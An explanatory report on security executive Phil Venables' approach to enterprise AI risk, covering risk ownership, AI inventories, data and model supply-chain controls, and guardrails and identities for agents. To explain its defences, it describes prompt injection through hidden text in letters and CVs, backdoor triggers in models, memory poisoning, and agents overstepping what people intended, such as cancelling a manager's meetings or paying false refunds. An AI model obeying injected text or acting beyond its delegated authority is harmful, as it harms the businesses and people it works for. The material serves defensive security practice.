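# Phil Venables on managing enterprise AI risk and securing AI deployments

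## Venables' central claim: AI risk belongs within existing risk management

Phil Venables is a security executive and investor who was the first chief information security officer (CISO) of Google Cloud, which rents computing and AI services to other organisations. A CISO is the executive responsible for an organisation's security. Since 2023 Venables has argued that organisations adopting AI can manage most of the risk with practices they already have, or should have. He is concerned with ordinary deployments, where someone has to be accountable for the results, such as when a company connects a language model to its customer records or lets an agent (an AI system that uses tools and acts in other systems to carry out tasks) pay its invoices.

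In security, a control is any measure that prevents, detects or limits a harmful event, such as a password rule or a cap on payments. Venables argues that most of the controls AI needs already exist but many companies apply them badly, and that the people already responsible for a company's risks should also be responsible for AI risk.

### Career and interests

Venables started as a software engineer, writing industrial control software and then cryptographic software for high-value payments. In 1995 he put one of the first banks on the internet, as he recounts in tl;dr sec's *Google Cloud CISO*, an interview from spring 2025. He later spent 17 years as Goldman Sachs' first CISO. He then became the firm's chief operational risk officer and a director of its bank, according to his biography in FS-ISAC's *Phil Venables*, the notes to an October 2023 podcast from the financial sector's threat-sharing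 body. Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, and much of what Venables says about AI sounds like that job applied to a new kind of system. At Google Cloud he ran the risk, compliance and privacy teams as well as security. By spring 2025 he had joined Ballistic Ventures, which invests in young cybersecurity companies, and remained an adviser to Google.

Both employers gave him a stake in the argument. Google sells AI services, and cautious customers are more likely to buy them if they believe familiar methods will contain the risk. While he was still CISO, Venables told Computer Weekly, in *Inside Google Cloud's secure AI framework*, that the security controls built into Vertex AI, Google's platform for AI applications, were an advantage over rival products. In a May 2024 interview with the McCrary Institute, he acknowledged that his optimism about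 AI helping defenders might come across as "talking my own game". At Ballistic, he now gains when security start-ups do well. On *The Former Google Cloud CISO's Take on AI*, a mid-2026 podcast from Alice, a company that sells AI security, he illustrated the benefits of AI for small security teams with Ballistic's investments, among them Armadin, whose agents carry out simulated attacks, and Above Security, which looks for insider threats. The central claim conflicts slightly with this second interest, since the measures he stresses most, such as multi-factor authentication and segmented networks, are decades old and don't need to be invented by start-ups.

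Venables posts on his personal blog every two weeks. He told tl;dr sec that security has plenty of technical writing but too little from practitioners on how to run a security programme, and the blog addresses that gap. One series covers the move from "artisanal" to "industrial" security. He said in the interview that a handful of experts can secure a single system, but securing thousands of interdependent systems is difficult. At one former employer, a routine encryption upgrade in a single product forced changes to every system in the company and took 18 months. He has also written about second-order risks, which arise from how people and systems adapt to a technology rather than from its direct failure. His main example is large populations of interacting agents. A book on scaling security before and after AI is due in early 2027.

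### Three separate subjects

On the Alice podcast, Venables separated three topics that discussions of "AI and security" tend to combine. The first was the security of AI, meaning everything an organisation does to deploy AI safely, lawfully and under proper management. The second was AI for security, where defenders use models to find flaws in code or investigate incidents. The third was the effect of AI on the whole security landscape, including attackers. His claim about existing risk management concerns the security of AI.

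Venables has become much more concerned about attackers' use of AI, but his advice has barely changed. In spring 2025 he told tl;dr sec that people overrated sophisticated attacker use of AI, since attackers mostly wanted better phishing emails and deepfakes. In an interview a year later, he described a "tidal wave of vulnerabilities" found by models, and worried even more that attackers could now work at ten or a hundred times their former volume. Most organisations with weak security had escaped so far, he said, because nobody had got round to attacking them. He still recommended strong authentication and tight access, but said companies must now apply them far more consistently, because an automated attacker will find the one system they missed.

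### From "basic elements" to a division of AI risk

The earliest version of the claim came with Google's Secure AI Framework, or SAIF, in June 2023. Venables presented it to the press as Google Cloud's CISO, and Axios' *Google lays out its vision for securing AI* lists its six recommendations:

- extend existing controls, such as encryption, to AI systems;
- widen threat intelligence to cover attacks on AI;
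- automate defences so that they respond quickly;
- review the security around models regularly;
- test that security with simulated attacks;
- build a team that understands AI risk and can work out where it belongs in the organisation's overall risk strategy.

Venables told Axios that organisations could manage many AI risks with "some of these basic elements", and that mature organisations already used many of the practices elsewhere. He said that securing AI had turned out to resemble managing access to data. He presented the basics as something to get right while others looked for more advanced methods.

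By the time of the Computer Weekly interview, Venables had a firmer structure with three parts. Software lifecycle risk is the risk that someone builds, changes or supplies software insecurely, and it covers models because models are also software. Data governance means the rules and records for where data comes from, who may use it and for what. Operational risk here includes whatever an AI system does once it is in use.

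Suppose an insurer uses a model to sort claims. If an intruder alters the model before the insurer installs it, that is a failure in the software lifecycle. If the insurer trains the model on medical records it had no right to use for that purpose, that is a failure of data governance. If a claimant hides text in a letter that makes the model approve the claim, the insurer faces an operational risk. This is an example of prompt injection, in which text placed in a model's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions. The three failures call for different specialists, whom a large insurer probably already employs.

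On BIML's *Silver Bullet Security Podcast 156* (2026), hosted by Gary McGraw, head of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, Venables explained why he sorts risks this way. He said people who discuss AI security fix too quickly on individual exploits. There will be thousands of attack techniques over the years, and a company that answers each one separately will never finish, so it does better to find the classes of control that deal with many at once. He also added identity and access, and testing and validation, to the list. Identity and access rests on least privilege, the practice of giving a person or program only the access its task needs. Engineers usually test conventional software when they change it, but a model's behaviour can drift without any change, so testing has to continue while the system runs.

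A few months later, on the Alice podcast, he returned to the original three plus identity. The exact number seems to matter little to him, but his claim has broadened. In 2023 he said the basics handled "many" risks, and by 2026 he was describing AI risk as a whole as "somewhat different and more pressured" but resting on the same principles.

### Who owns the risk

Enterprise risk management is the process by which an organisation identifies, owns, limits and reports all its risks together. Typically a named executive owns each risk, staff rate its likelihood and severity, and anything above an agreed limit goes to a senior committee or the board. Under this process, an insurer's head of claims, for example, answers for the claims model much as they do for the claims staff.

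Venables treats banks as a model for managing AI risk. He told BIML that they have used algorithms and machine learning for years, so they already have compliance staff and lawyers who understand such systems, and specialist teams that test models independently of the people who built them. AI risk in a bank "doesn't live in one place", and several teams each examine a proposed use before it goes ahead.

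He finds this rare outside banking, and in other industries the work tends to fall to the CISO. He said he had several times watched a CISO present a security plan for AI and get the board's approval, only for the directors to ask about bias, privacy and safety as well. The CISO then looks round for the legal and compliance people. Venables thinks CISOs should accept the wider job and become something like chief digital risk officers. He had told the McCrary Institute much the same in 2024, with one qualification. In financial firms, a chief risk officer works alongside the CISO as a check. Venables wanted more organisations to have both roles, so that one person could build security into products while another independently validated the result. A CISO who takes on all of AI risk without such a counterpart ends up checking their own work.

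Venables' former colleagues Kaganovich and Chuvakin give more detailed advice on how to assess and escalate AI risk. In *7 key questions CISOs need to answer to drive secure, effective AI*, written for Google Cloud's Office of the CISO, they advise companies to start with their existing governance and rank each use of AI by agreed criteria: whether it faces the public, touches sensitive data, makes important decisions about individuals, or supports a critical application. The ranking determines when a person must review, approve or override what the system does. They want technical controls to enforce those triggers, because nobody can monitor a rule that exists only in a policy document.

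All these criteria concern the use and hardly mention the model, which fits Venables' focus on the whole process. He told a Cloud Security Alliance symposium that the problem is more than a technical matter and is "an end-to-end business process or mission objective", according to VentureBeat's *Google Cloud's security chief warns cyber defenses must evolve*. The same model can draft a lunch menu or release a payment, and assessing the model alone would give both uses the same rating. Looking at the whole process also brings in harms that a security team would not normally count. According to FS-ISAC's notes from 2023, Venables was already saying that the framework needed to cover legal, compliance and reputational risk.

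### The AI inventory

None of this works for systems that nobody knows about. An AI inventory is a maintained record of the AI systems an organisation uses, with their owners, data and purposes. For agents, it also needs to show what each one can access and whether it is still in use. IF4IT's *AI Governance Is an Inventory Problem* (2026) gives the example of a team that builds an agent to reconcile invoices, grants it access to a finance system and a shared mailbox, and then turns to other work. Months later, the agent's owner has changed jobs, but the agent's credentials still work.

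SC Media describes three ways to find such systems. Analysts can search network traffic for calls to outside AI services, which exposes staff using unapproved tools. They can also check which applications on the company's existing list contain AI features, and ask employees what they use. Checking applications matters most for AI inside suppliers' products, because when a supplier adds a model to its payroll software and runs it on its own servers, the customer may see nothing unusual on its network. The company then sorts the systems it finds into tiers, with those that handle regulated data or make consequential decisions at the top and those that use only public data for minor tasks at the bottom.

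Companies appear to overestimate how complete their AI inventories are. Hitachi Research Institute cites 2026 findings from the Purple Book Community and ArmorCode that 86% of security leaders claimed a complete AI inventory, while 59% admitted to unsanctioned AI in their organisations. If both figures describe the same group, at least 45% gave both answers, which are hard to reconcile. ArmorCode, probably the "Armacode" that Venables names as a Ballistic company in the Alice transcript, sells vulnerability management tools and so has some interest in the gap. But a Cloud Security Alliance report cited by IF4IT similarly found that more than four in five organisations had discovered at least one agent or automated workflow unknown to their security or IT teams.

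The advice to begin with an AI inventory comes from Google, not Venables. Google Cloud's *Risk tiering AI use case* puts discovery and inventory first among five elements common to the main AI standards and the EU's AI Act. Venables told tl;dr sec that a company that measures how quickly it could rebuild everything from nothing will have to fix its inventory along the way, but he was talking about computer systems in general. His approach to AI still depends on an inventory, because a company cannot limit the access of an agent it does not know about.

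### The case against a separate AI function

The best argument against creating a new department for AI risk is that it would have to work through the people who already run the company's systems, because they are the ones who can stop a bad payment or withdraw access to a database. A new department would also repeat work. Venables told the symposium audience that with common frameworks, each deployment doesn't have to start from scratch.

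Standards and regulators have largely taken the same approach. OWASP's *General controls* explains that ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI, extends an organisation's existing risk management system, and that ISO 5338 extends its software lifecycle practices. In *Governance in AI*, Miranda and Shankar report that New York's financial regulator expects firms to handle AI risk within their existing cybersecurity frameworks, but they add that traditional IT controls are not enough on their own. Yee-Sobraques (2026) goes further in *The Infinite Surface*, arguing that enterprise risk management rests on the assumption that a failure has a traceable point of entry, and that AI breaks this assumption.

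Venables also cites research by Google's DevOps Research and Assessment team, which studies how organisations produce software. In his summary, AI made companies with disciplined development more productive and made chaotic development more chaotic. He takes this as a reason to repair the foundations first. He told BIML that very few organisations have well-developed data governance, and he regards the banks' arrangements as exceptional. An ordinary company without such governance or arrangements must therefore build much of the structure into which its AI risk is supposed to fit.

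Venables concedes part of this difficulty. In the talk that VentureBeat reported, he said that using AI safely takes "a set of techniques that many teams have not historically brought together". The data specialists, software engineers and risk managers who use those techniques may never have worked on the same project. He also said of records showing where training data came from that "you can't just wish this were true"; somebody has to curate the data and track its use.

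## Protecting data, models and the AI supply chain

The first control Venables described in his Cloud Security Alliance talk was curating data. He then turned to the model and the tools engineers use to train, tune and test it. Tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples so that it suits a particular task.

### Training, tuning and test data

Venables said it was vital to reduce the risk of data poisoning, the deliberate alteration of training data to make a model misbehave. According to VentureBeat, he wanted companies to sanitise and protect the data they use for training and tuning, and to maintain its provenance with "strong integrity". Provenance is the verifiable record of where data, code or a model came from and how it has changed.

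Cleaning the data removes errors, duplicates and material the model should never learn. Access limits then stop people from altering the data. If a source later turns out to be bad, provenance records let the company find every model trained on it.

*Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group that Google co-founded, explains that an attacker can poison training data by posting false material on public web pages and waiting for AI developers to collect it. Some datasets also contain links to outside pages, whose owners can change the content after someone has checked it. Securing the company's own storage prevents neither problem. Cleaning can also corrupt good data if a reviewer is careless or a tool is faulty, so the coalition wants a record of every transformation as well as every source.

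Customer data carries a further risk, even when the company has the right to train on it. Chuvakin, Stone and Popova-Jones point out in *Securing AI*, a paper from Google Cloud's Office of the CISO, that a model can memorise records, which an attacker may later extract. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends encryption and access controls, much as Venables does, but also collecting less data and anonymising it, which leaves fewer personal details for a model to memorise.

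Venables wanted the same access controls on test data, which he said "can influence model behavior in interesting and potentially risky ways". The likely reason is that engineers use test scores to choose between versions of a model and to decide when to stop adjusting it. Someone who removes the hard cases from a test set can get a bad model released without touching the training data. If test examples get into the training data, the model may score well because it was trained on the answers. The coalition adds that an attacker could also fake the test results, and recommends tamper-proof records of how each test ran and its results.

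### Tampering with the model

A model consists largely of weights, the numbers it learns in training, and the code that defines its structure and runs it. Venables warned that if companies don't prevent tampering with the software, the weights or other parameters, they face "multiple different flavors of backdoor risks". A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when an attacker supplies the right trigger.

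Suppose a bank uses a model to screen loan applications. An attacker could add code that approves any application containing a certain phrase. They could get much the same result by tuning the model on doctored examples and replacing the original weights, and no code would look wrong. Or they could change the training settings so that the model learns mostly from a source they control. Ordinary tests would probably miss all three attacks, because the tester doesn't know the phrase.

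A cruder attack hides a malicious program in the model file. Chuvakin (2025), in *Same same but also different*, describes downloaded models that appeared safe but contained code that could steal data and give attackers control of the user's machine. Some file formats allow this, notably Python's pickle, which can run code as soon as someone loads the file. The coalition recommends banning such formats. Safe formats work well against this attack, but they don't protect against a backdoor in the weights.

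Signing, controlled builds and access limits make tampering harder. To sign a model, its developer computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and signs it with a private key. The customer recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. Changing even one weight gives a different hash, so the check fails. The coalition recommends checking after training, before deployment and while the model runs. Venables didn't mention signing in VentureBeat's account of the talk, but on the Alice podcast he listed binary authorization, which lets only approved software run, among the basics that companies should apply everywhere. A company could apply it to models too.

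A signature shows that nobody has changed the model file since the developer signed it, but not that the developer trained the model on sound data or that nobody interfered with the training. Google (2023) proposed filling part of this gap with SLSA, a specification for recording how software was built. A build system that follows SLSA restricts tampering and produces a signed record of everything that went into the product. For a model, Google wanted the record to include details of its training, which could help users spot a model trained on data known to be bad.

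Venables made the general case for SLSA the same month. In FS-ISAC's notes, he says that companies need to know how software was built and protected, and that a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components, isn't enough.

### What carries over from software security

Much of this is ordinary software security. Engineers already lock the versions of the outside code they use, scan it for known flaws, and have a second person review changes, and these practices also work for the code around a model. Chuvakin, drawing on Google's paper *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, says existing measures should "readily adapt" to AI, but he warns against copying the old risk models unchanged.

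AI differs from conventional software partly because data determines much of what the system does, and tools for versioning datasets are less mature than those for code. A second difference is that reviewers can't read a model's billions of weights the way they can read a program and tell what it will do. Training also tends to happen in improvised steps that nobody records in one place. Chuvakin lists the greater emphasis on provenance as a third difference, though it seems to be a consequence of the other two, since a model's history matters more when nobody can inspect the model itself.

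A programmer can often fix a flaw in ordinary software by correcting a few lines and rebuilding it the same day, but a company that finds poisoned data may have to retrain the model, which can be slow and expensive. The time and expense of retraining also make it harder to verify a model by building it again and comparing the results.

Google has addressed the problem of inspection partly with "data cards" and "model cards", which describe the data and components behind a model. Venables compared them to software bills of materials in his Computer Weekly interview. The coalition finds that existing model cards vary in format and quality, and proposes a standard version with signed claims, though a signature can only verify who made a claim and not whether it is true.

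### Testing Venables' list against the coalition's

The coalition's paper covers the supply chain in far more detail than Venables does, and several of its additions fit easily under his headings. It recommends that developers record mixture weights, the proportions in which a model learns from different sources. In the paper's example, 80% of the data comes from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. An insider who raised the forum share could change the model without altering any documents. The paper also covers checkpoints, the copies that engineers save during a long training run. An insider could alter the latest checkpoint and force a restart, so that training resumes from the compromised copy.

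Retrieval data is a more serious omission. Many companies connect an unmodified model to a store of documents, which the system searches for passages relevant to each question. Venables named three kinds of data (training, tuning and test), and these documents are a fourth, in which a false passage can change the answer immediately. The coalition wants companies to control who can write to the store, check what goes into it and keep different customers' material apart. Venables' input filters, which check what reaches the model, might catch a hidden instruction in a document but are unlikely to catch a wrong price.

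The paper criticises Google's Secure AI Framework and similar schemes for paying too little attention to provenance, integrity checks and models from untrusted sources. Two of its three editors work at Google, so this is partly self-criticism. The criticism is fairer to the framework than to Venables' talk, which gave provenance a prominent place. The paper lists some three dozen threats without ranking them by likelihood, so a small company would struggle to know where to start. Venables' shorter list is easier to act on.

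Neither list is much use if a company protects only the part that currently gets the most attention. The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) warns policymakers against this habit, citing the focus on training data around 2017 and on model weights now. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* deliberately repeats some controls, including provenance, at several stages because a gap at any one stage can undermine the whole system.

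### An illustrative example: tuning a downloaded model

A hypothetical energy company wants a model to draft replies to billing complaints. It downloads a free model and tunes it on five years of customer correspondence. Google expects companies that store models, as well as those that create them, to track the data, code, models and transformation tools they use. The records below combine the coalition's recommendations with Chuvakin's basic questions about who made each item and from what. The approvers are adapted from the arrangement Venables admires in banks, where several teams examine a proposed use.

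| Step | What the company records | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Download the model | Source, version, hash, signature, file format, supplier's model card | Security team |
| Select customer records | Database and dates, permitted purpose, details removed, hash of the final set | Data owner and privacy lawyer |
| Tune the model | Code version, settings, mix of sources, signed checkpoints | A second engineer, after reviewing the code |
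| Test it | Test set and its hash, test code, full results | A tester from outside the project |
| Release it | Hash and signature of the approved version, named owner, previous version to restore | Head of customer service |

With these records, the company could tell if someone swapped the model after testing, because its hash would no longer match. If an engineer used the wrong database, the privacy lawyer could see that the data didn't match the approved set. If a flaw later emerged in the original model, the company would know that its own version was affected.

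Other failures would remain undetected. If the original developer had trained a backdoor into the model before signing it, the signature would still be valid. The model card might also be wrong about the training data, and the energy company would have copied the error into its records.

The company's own records could also mislead the model. Suppose a group of fraudsters had sent hundreds of similar complaints over the years and staff had usually paid them. The letters would be real and their provenance accurately recorded, but the model might still learn to grant refunds in response to certain wording. The provenance records also wouldn't show whether the model had memorised somebody's account number. A tester might discover that, but only by asking the model the right question.

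### Dependence on a few model suppliers

A company that rents a model over the internet has less control than the energy company, because it can't check the model file and the supplier may change or withdraw the service. Since a handful of suppliers provide most of the leading models, a failure at one can affect many customers at once.

Venables sees this as a familiar problem. On the Alice podcast, he compared it to reliance on the largest cloud providers, which companies manage by spreading their systems across several clouds and their own machines. Regulators had already worried about many banks using the same few clouds. FM magazine's *Banks take steps to reduce potential cloud computing risks, Google survey finds* reports that 83% of 1,300 financial leaders said they used the cloud as part of their main computing infrastructure, and that most of their companies were considering using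 more than one provider. Considering this does not mean they could switch providers during an outage, and Google had an interest in reassuring the regulators.

He also said that most organisations he had seen were careful not to depend wholly on one model. They already switch models often to get a better price, using a cheap one for simple tasks and a more capable one for harder tasks. Others pay an intermediary to handle this. Venables gave the examples of Harvey in legal services and Rogo in investment banking, which let customers choose between models and do much of the testing. This is convenient, but it leaves the seller to judge whether the model is good enough, whereas the banks Venables holds up as an example have independent teams to do that.

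In June 2026, an export control order forced Anthropic to disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its other models stayed available. Zafar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that access returned around 1 July. A company with a tested alternative could keep working during those weeks, which supports Venables' advice.

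Still, models are harder to swap than clouds, because two models can answer the same question differently, while a program should behave the same way on either cloud. So the company has to test the alternative model in advance, with its own instructions and data, and repeat the tests when either model changes. Tuning makes switching harder because the adjusted weights don't transfer to a different model. Our energy company could keep using its downloaded copy if the supplier disappeared, but to move to another model it would have to tune again, using the records it had kept.

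Switching also fails when the backup depends on the same model. The podcast's host raised this problem of hidden dependencies, and Venables' reply was mostly about companies that choose their own models. A law firm might buy a research tool from one vendor and a contract checker from another, and count them as two suppliers. If both tools run on the same model, an outage of that model stops both. A shared flaw could be worse, because both tools might make the same mistake and appear to confirm each other.

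A company can reduce this risk by recording which model each product uses. The Information Security Forum suggests asking suppliers who their subcontractors are, whether they will give notice when a model changes, and how the customer could leave without disrupting its business. In the FS-ISAC notes, Venables is doubtful about treating supply-chain risk as a matter of third-party assessment, but the customer of a hosted model may have little other information. He also discusses a 2023 outage at the US Federal Aviation Administration that grounded flights for several hours. He said people concentrated on preventing another failure, when the main issue was the dependence on a single system.

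## Limiting what AI systems and agents can do

Good records and signed files let a company confirm that it is running the model it approved, but it still can't be sure what the model will do. On the Alice podcast, Venables said that a model asked the same question ten times may not always give the right answer. He said some processes, such as financial transactions, health transactions and critical infrastructure, need "absolute determinism", meaning that the same conditions always produce the same result. Since the model can't provide this, the company has to enforce fixed rules through guardrails, which are checks outside the model that allow, block or limit its inputs, outputs or actions.

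Venables said companies already limit what their employees can do. A bank clerk may be careless or dishonest, so the bank's systems refuse any transfer above the clerk's limit.

Guardrails can limit the damage when the model is wrong, but they can't deliver "absolute determinism." A cap on payments, for example, limits how much an agent can pay, but the agent may still pay the wrong person an amount below the cap. Making the model more consistent wouldn't solve this either, because it could give the same wrong answer every time.

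### Filters, sandboxes and circuit breakers

Venables had set out most of the individual measures in his Cloud Security Alliance talk. According to VentureBeat, he wanted companies to filter what goes into a model, partly to catch prompt injection. His example was text embedded in an image, which a filter that reads only typed text would miss.

Deciding whether a sentence is an attack takes interpretation, so companies often use another model as the filter, and that model's behaviour varies too. Venables told BIML that agents could still usefully verify other agents' code if they were independent enough, but that people would probably always have to review the most critical code, such as what a bank uses to sign trillion-dollar payments.

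An output filter can catch an account number before it reaches the wrong customer. Venables also recommended "circuit breakers", which restrict how a model can change data or operate physical equipment. Just as an electrical circuit breaker trips when the current gets too high, whatever the cause, a software version could stop an agent that has deleted a thousand records in a minute, even if no one yet knows why. The cause may well be innocent. "It's not just adversarial-driven behavior, but also accidental model behavior," Venables said.

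He recommended sandboxing and least privilege for all AI applications. Sandboxing means running a program in a restricted environment, where it can reach only the files and network addresses it needs. Suppose a company uses a model to summarise job applications, and one applicant hides an instruction to email everyone else's CV to an outside address. If the program can read only one folder and cannot send email, the attack fails even if no filter detects the instruction. The hidden text could still cause the model to write a glowing summary, because the company allows it to write summaries.

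Venables also called for "pervasive logging". Logs rarely stop anything by themselves, but without them a company can't reconstruct what an agent did. The security blog jcmunera argues that logs should record both what an agent did and why. Recording why is hard because an agent's explanation is also model output and may not be the real reason. It is safer to also keep the instructions and documents the agent received, so that an investigator can look for the cause independently.

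### Three kinds of identity for agents

Least privilege requires a company to decide whose privileges an agent has. On the Alice podcast, Venables described three arrangements and thought each suited different work.

In the first, a person delegates permissions to the agent. A manager's assistant agent might read her calendar and book travel in her name. It is clear who should answer for the booking, but if the log records only her name, nobody can tell later whether she or the agent made it. The agent can also get more access than it needs. If it uses her account and she can open the payroll files, the agent can open them too, even though it doesn't need them to book travel.

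An agent may instead have its own permissions as part of a business process, such as matching invoices to orders overnight. The company can then limit its access to what the job requires, and the log separates its actions from everyone else's. But its actions aren't each tied to a particular person, so accountability depends on the owner named in the AI inventory. Staff may also use the agent to get round their own restrictions. If it can read every invoice and answers questions from anyone, a junior employee can ask it about invoices that they aren't allowed to open. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says more generally that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take there, so security teams must also verify who it is acting for.

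Venables' third arrangement is a temporary identity, which exists only while an agent completes one subtask for other agents. It limits access most tightly, because a stolen credential may no longer work an hour later. But it makes accountability harder, because the identity no longer exists by the time anyone investigates. The log therefore has to link the identity to the agent that created it and to the person or process that started the work.

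Such chains also tend to pass on too much access. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends that each agent in a chain have narrower permissions than the one before, but finds that this often fails in practice. In the travel example, the manager's agent might ask a second agent to compare fares. The second agent needs the dates and destination, but not her card number.

### Shift down

Security teams have spent years trying to "shift left", which means dealing with security earlier in development. Venables recommended this in an earlier interview with VentureBeat about attacks on the interfaces between programs. In June 2025 he told tl;dr sec that shifting left was still important but that companies should now "shift down", his term for building controls into the shared platform so that everything running on it inherits them.

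SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form, illustrates the difference. A company that shifts left gives its programmers a tool that warns them as they write code vulnerable to it, but they still have to read the warning and fix the code in every application. A company that shifts down gives them a framework that always handles what the user types as plain data, so the vulnerability rarely arises. Venables said shifting down could also cover reliability and the gradual release of new versions.

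He also gave some evidence that customers accept controls set for them. When Google Cloud shipped a set of changes with the security features already on, about 99.5% of customers left them on, even though some of the changes could break existing systems. Some of those customers may never have looked at the settings, but the features stayed on either way. The approach has a drawback that he didn't mention in that discussion, which is that a mistake in the platform also affects everything that runs on it.

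Shifting left does little to help with an agent that a company buys, because the supplier has already developed it. As the host of the Alice podcast put it, "there is no left". Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* explains that the buyer doesn't control the agent's code, its prompts or the tests behind it. Venables answered that a bought agent should inherit controls from the environment it runs in and from the interfaces it uses to reach other systems.

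However, many bought agents run on the supplier's servers, where the customer's environment can't restrict them. The customer can still apply controls at the interfaces the agents use and in the systems behind them. Venables cited a payments gateway and a stock-ordering system as examples, and said he wouldn't want to build the controls only into the agents that use them. If the payments gateway checks every request, its controls apply to any agent that uses it, regardless of who built the agent or where it runs.

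### The comparison with trading

Venables bases this approach on high-frequency trading, in which firms use algorithms to place large numbers of orders very quickly. He said banks always surround these algorithms, whether or not they come from machine learning, with independent checks that detect when an algorithm is going "off the rails" and block it. A check might block an order that is far too large or priced far from the market, regardless of how the algorithm arrived at it.

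The Chicago Fed reported in 2012 that some brokers might loosen these checks to submit orders faster, while others had none of their own and relied on the exchange, whose controls might not stop a bad order before someone traded on it. Firms also depended on exchanges to report completed trades. Some reports arrived almost immediately, but others took hours. Faulty software had cost Knight Capital, a US trading firm, $461 million that August.

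Companies that use agents could easily repeat these mistakes. Approval steps slow an agent down, so the people who want its work done will press for fewer approvals. A supplier and its customer may each assume that the other is checking payments. Reading the log the next morning is too late to stop a payment.

The comparison works less well for tasks that are hard to measure. A trading firm can write rules about the price and quantity of every order, but nobody can write an equally simple rule for whether an agent has given a customer fair advice.

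### An illustrative example: a refund agent with two limits

Suppose an online clothes shop lets an agent answer complaints and issue refunds. The payment system enforces the shop's limits of £200 per refund and £5,000 per day, which the agent can't change. On an ordinary day, the agent pays 80 genuine refunds averaging £40. These total £3,200, leaving £1,800 of the daily limit unused. The table assumes that each problem occurs in addition to those refunds. All figures are invented.

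| Problem | What the payment system does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads £45.00 as £4,500 | Refuses, because the refund is over £200 | None |
| The agent gets stuck and keeps repeating a £150 refund | Pays 12 duplicates, then refuses the rest | £1,800 |
| A customer falsely claims that a £180 coat never arrived | Pays | £180 |
| Ten people a day make false claims of £100 each | Pays all of them | £30,000 over 30 days |
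| The agent rejects a genuine £90 claim | Receives no request to check | £90, borne by the customer |

The limits work well against large errors and cap the losses from fast ones, but the cap can also delay genuine refunds. If the agent got stuck in a loop before the day's first genuine claim, it could pay out £4,950 in 33 refunds. Customers with real complaints would then have to wait until someone raised the limit or the next day began.

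Limits on an agent's actions let through small, plausible errors, which language models are prone to make. In *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable*, a post on Salesforce's engineering blog, Mui describes a test of an early refund agent in which an engineer typed "my very valid and very verified email". The agent accepted this as proof of identity and prepared to issue the refund. A limit on the amount would not have stopped it if the refund was small enough.

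The shop could also add rules about things other than amounts. If the payment system allowed only one refund per order, it would stop the duplicates at the first attempt. If it also required a delivery record from the courier, it would catch some of the false claims about missing coats, though couriers make mistakes. Such rules work only if the agent can't alter the records they depend on. If the agent had permission to mark parcels as lost, someone could persuade it to do so falsely, and the payment system would then apply its rule to a false record.

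The ten daily claims are harder to stop, because each may look reasonable and the total stays under the limit. Forrester warns that an agent's actions can each comply with the rules but together produce an outcome that doesn't. Someone at the shop would have to notice that refunds had risen by almost a third, which is ordinary work for a fraud analyst.

### What Venables considers unsettled

Venables compares AI agents today to the internet of the late 1990s, when companies had browsers, web servers and firewalls but no agreed way of connecting them. Common designs emerged over several years, and engineers then added security to them. He says someone invents a new agent design almost every day, and he doesn't expect stable security practice until people settle on a few designs for particular problems.

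Venables told BIML that everyone agrees "we should do agent security", but nobody really knows what it means. An agent may use files of written instructions called skills, documents it retrieves and a memory of earlier work. A company has to protect each of these and decide which agents share them. He mentioned several efforts to turn general principles into specific controls, including AIUC-1, a standard that auditors can check a company against. Governments are at an earlier stage. NIST, the US standards agency, launched an initiative on agent standards in February 2026, and its cybersecurity centre released a draft concept paper on identifying and authorising agents.

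A company that builds its security around one agent design may have to rebuild it if that design changes. Limits in the payment system are less likely to need rebuilding, since they apply however the agents are arranged.

Venables also asked what should happen after a company's controls block a supplier's agent. Companies have no standard way to tell the supplier, in his words, "we blocked you because you were doing something crazy". The supplier may need to see the conversation to find the fault, but the conversation may contain a customer's personal details.

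Venables said that if a system keeps rejecting an agent, someone has to find out whether the agent is breaking a sensible policy or the company never gave it the permissions its job requires. If the clothes shop's agent kept asking to refund £4,500, the supplier would need to fix the agent. If it kept asking to refund £230 because the shop had started selling more expensive coats, the shop would need to raise its limit.

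## Where familiar security practice may fall short

Venables treats an AI agent as a new case of an old problem, a worker whose behaviour the company can't fully predict. This comparison is open to dispute, because agents may not resemble the workers and software that companies already know how to limit. People also disagree about whether basic controls can keep out attackers who use AI, and Venables doubts that anyone understands the risks that arise when many companies' agents interact.

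### Are agents different in kind from earlier software?

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), agents create a new class of security problems that existing frameworks were not designed to address. The forum is an industry body founded by leading AI developers, so its members build the systems it warns about.

Its main concern is that a language model can't reliably tell its instructions from the other text it reads. A payroll program can store a letter containing the words "pay everyone double" without acting on them, because it keeps its code separate from the text it stores. A language model receives its instructions and the letter as one stream of text. Prompt injection exploits this, and it can do more harm through an agent than through a chatbot because an agent can act on what it reads.

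An agent's memory can prolong the harm from an attack. An attacker's email might get a purchasing agent to record that a supplier has changed banks, and the agent could pay the wrong account weeks later, after someone had found and deleted the email. The forum also warns about compromised tools, which can run malicious code and slip new instructions to the model along with their results.

OpenAI also warns that a valid credential doesn't settle which actions an agent may take. A manager's AI travel agent might log in correctly and then cancel her meetings so she can take a cheaper flight. The calendar system can check whether the account is allowed to cancel meetings, but not whether she wanted them cancelled.

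Venables replied on the Alice podcast that organisations "don't depend on correct human behavior" either. Clerks fall for forged letters, and a clerk's login doesn't reveal what the clerk intends. The comparison is sound for limiting damage, since a cap on payments works the same way whether a person or an agent asks for the money.

Familiar security practice accounts less well for how AI agents fail. A forged letter will fool some of fifty clerks and make others suspicious, because their experience and temperaments differ. But the same trick may work on all fifty agents running on the same model, and an attacker with access to that model can practise on it beforehand.

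Companies also give staff more access than they need and rely on them not to use the excess. Most employees never look through the shared drive because they are busy and don't want to lose their jobs. Neither constraint applies to an agent searching for a useful file, so access that was tolerable for a person may be dangerous for an agent acting on that person's behalf.

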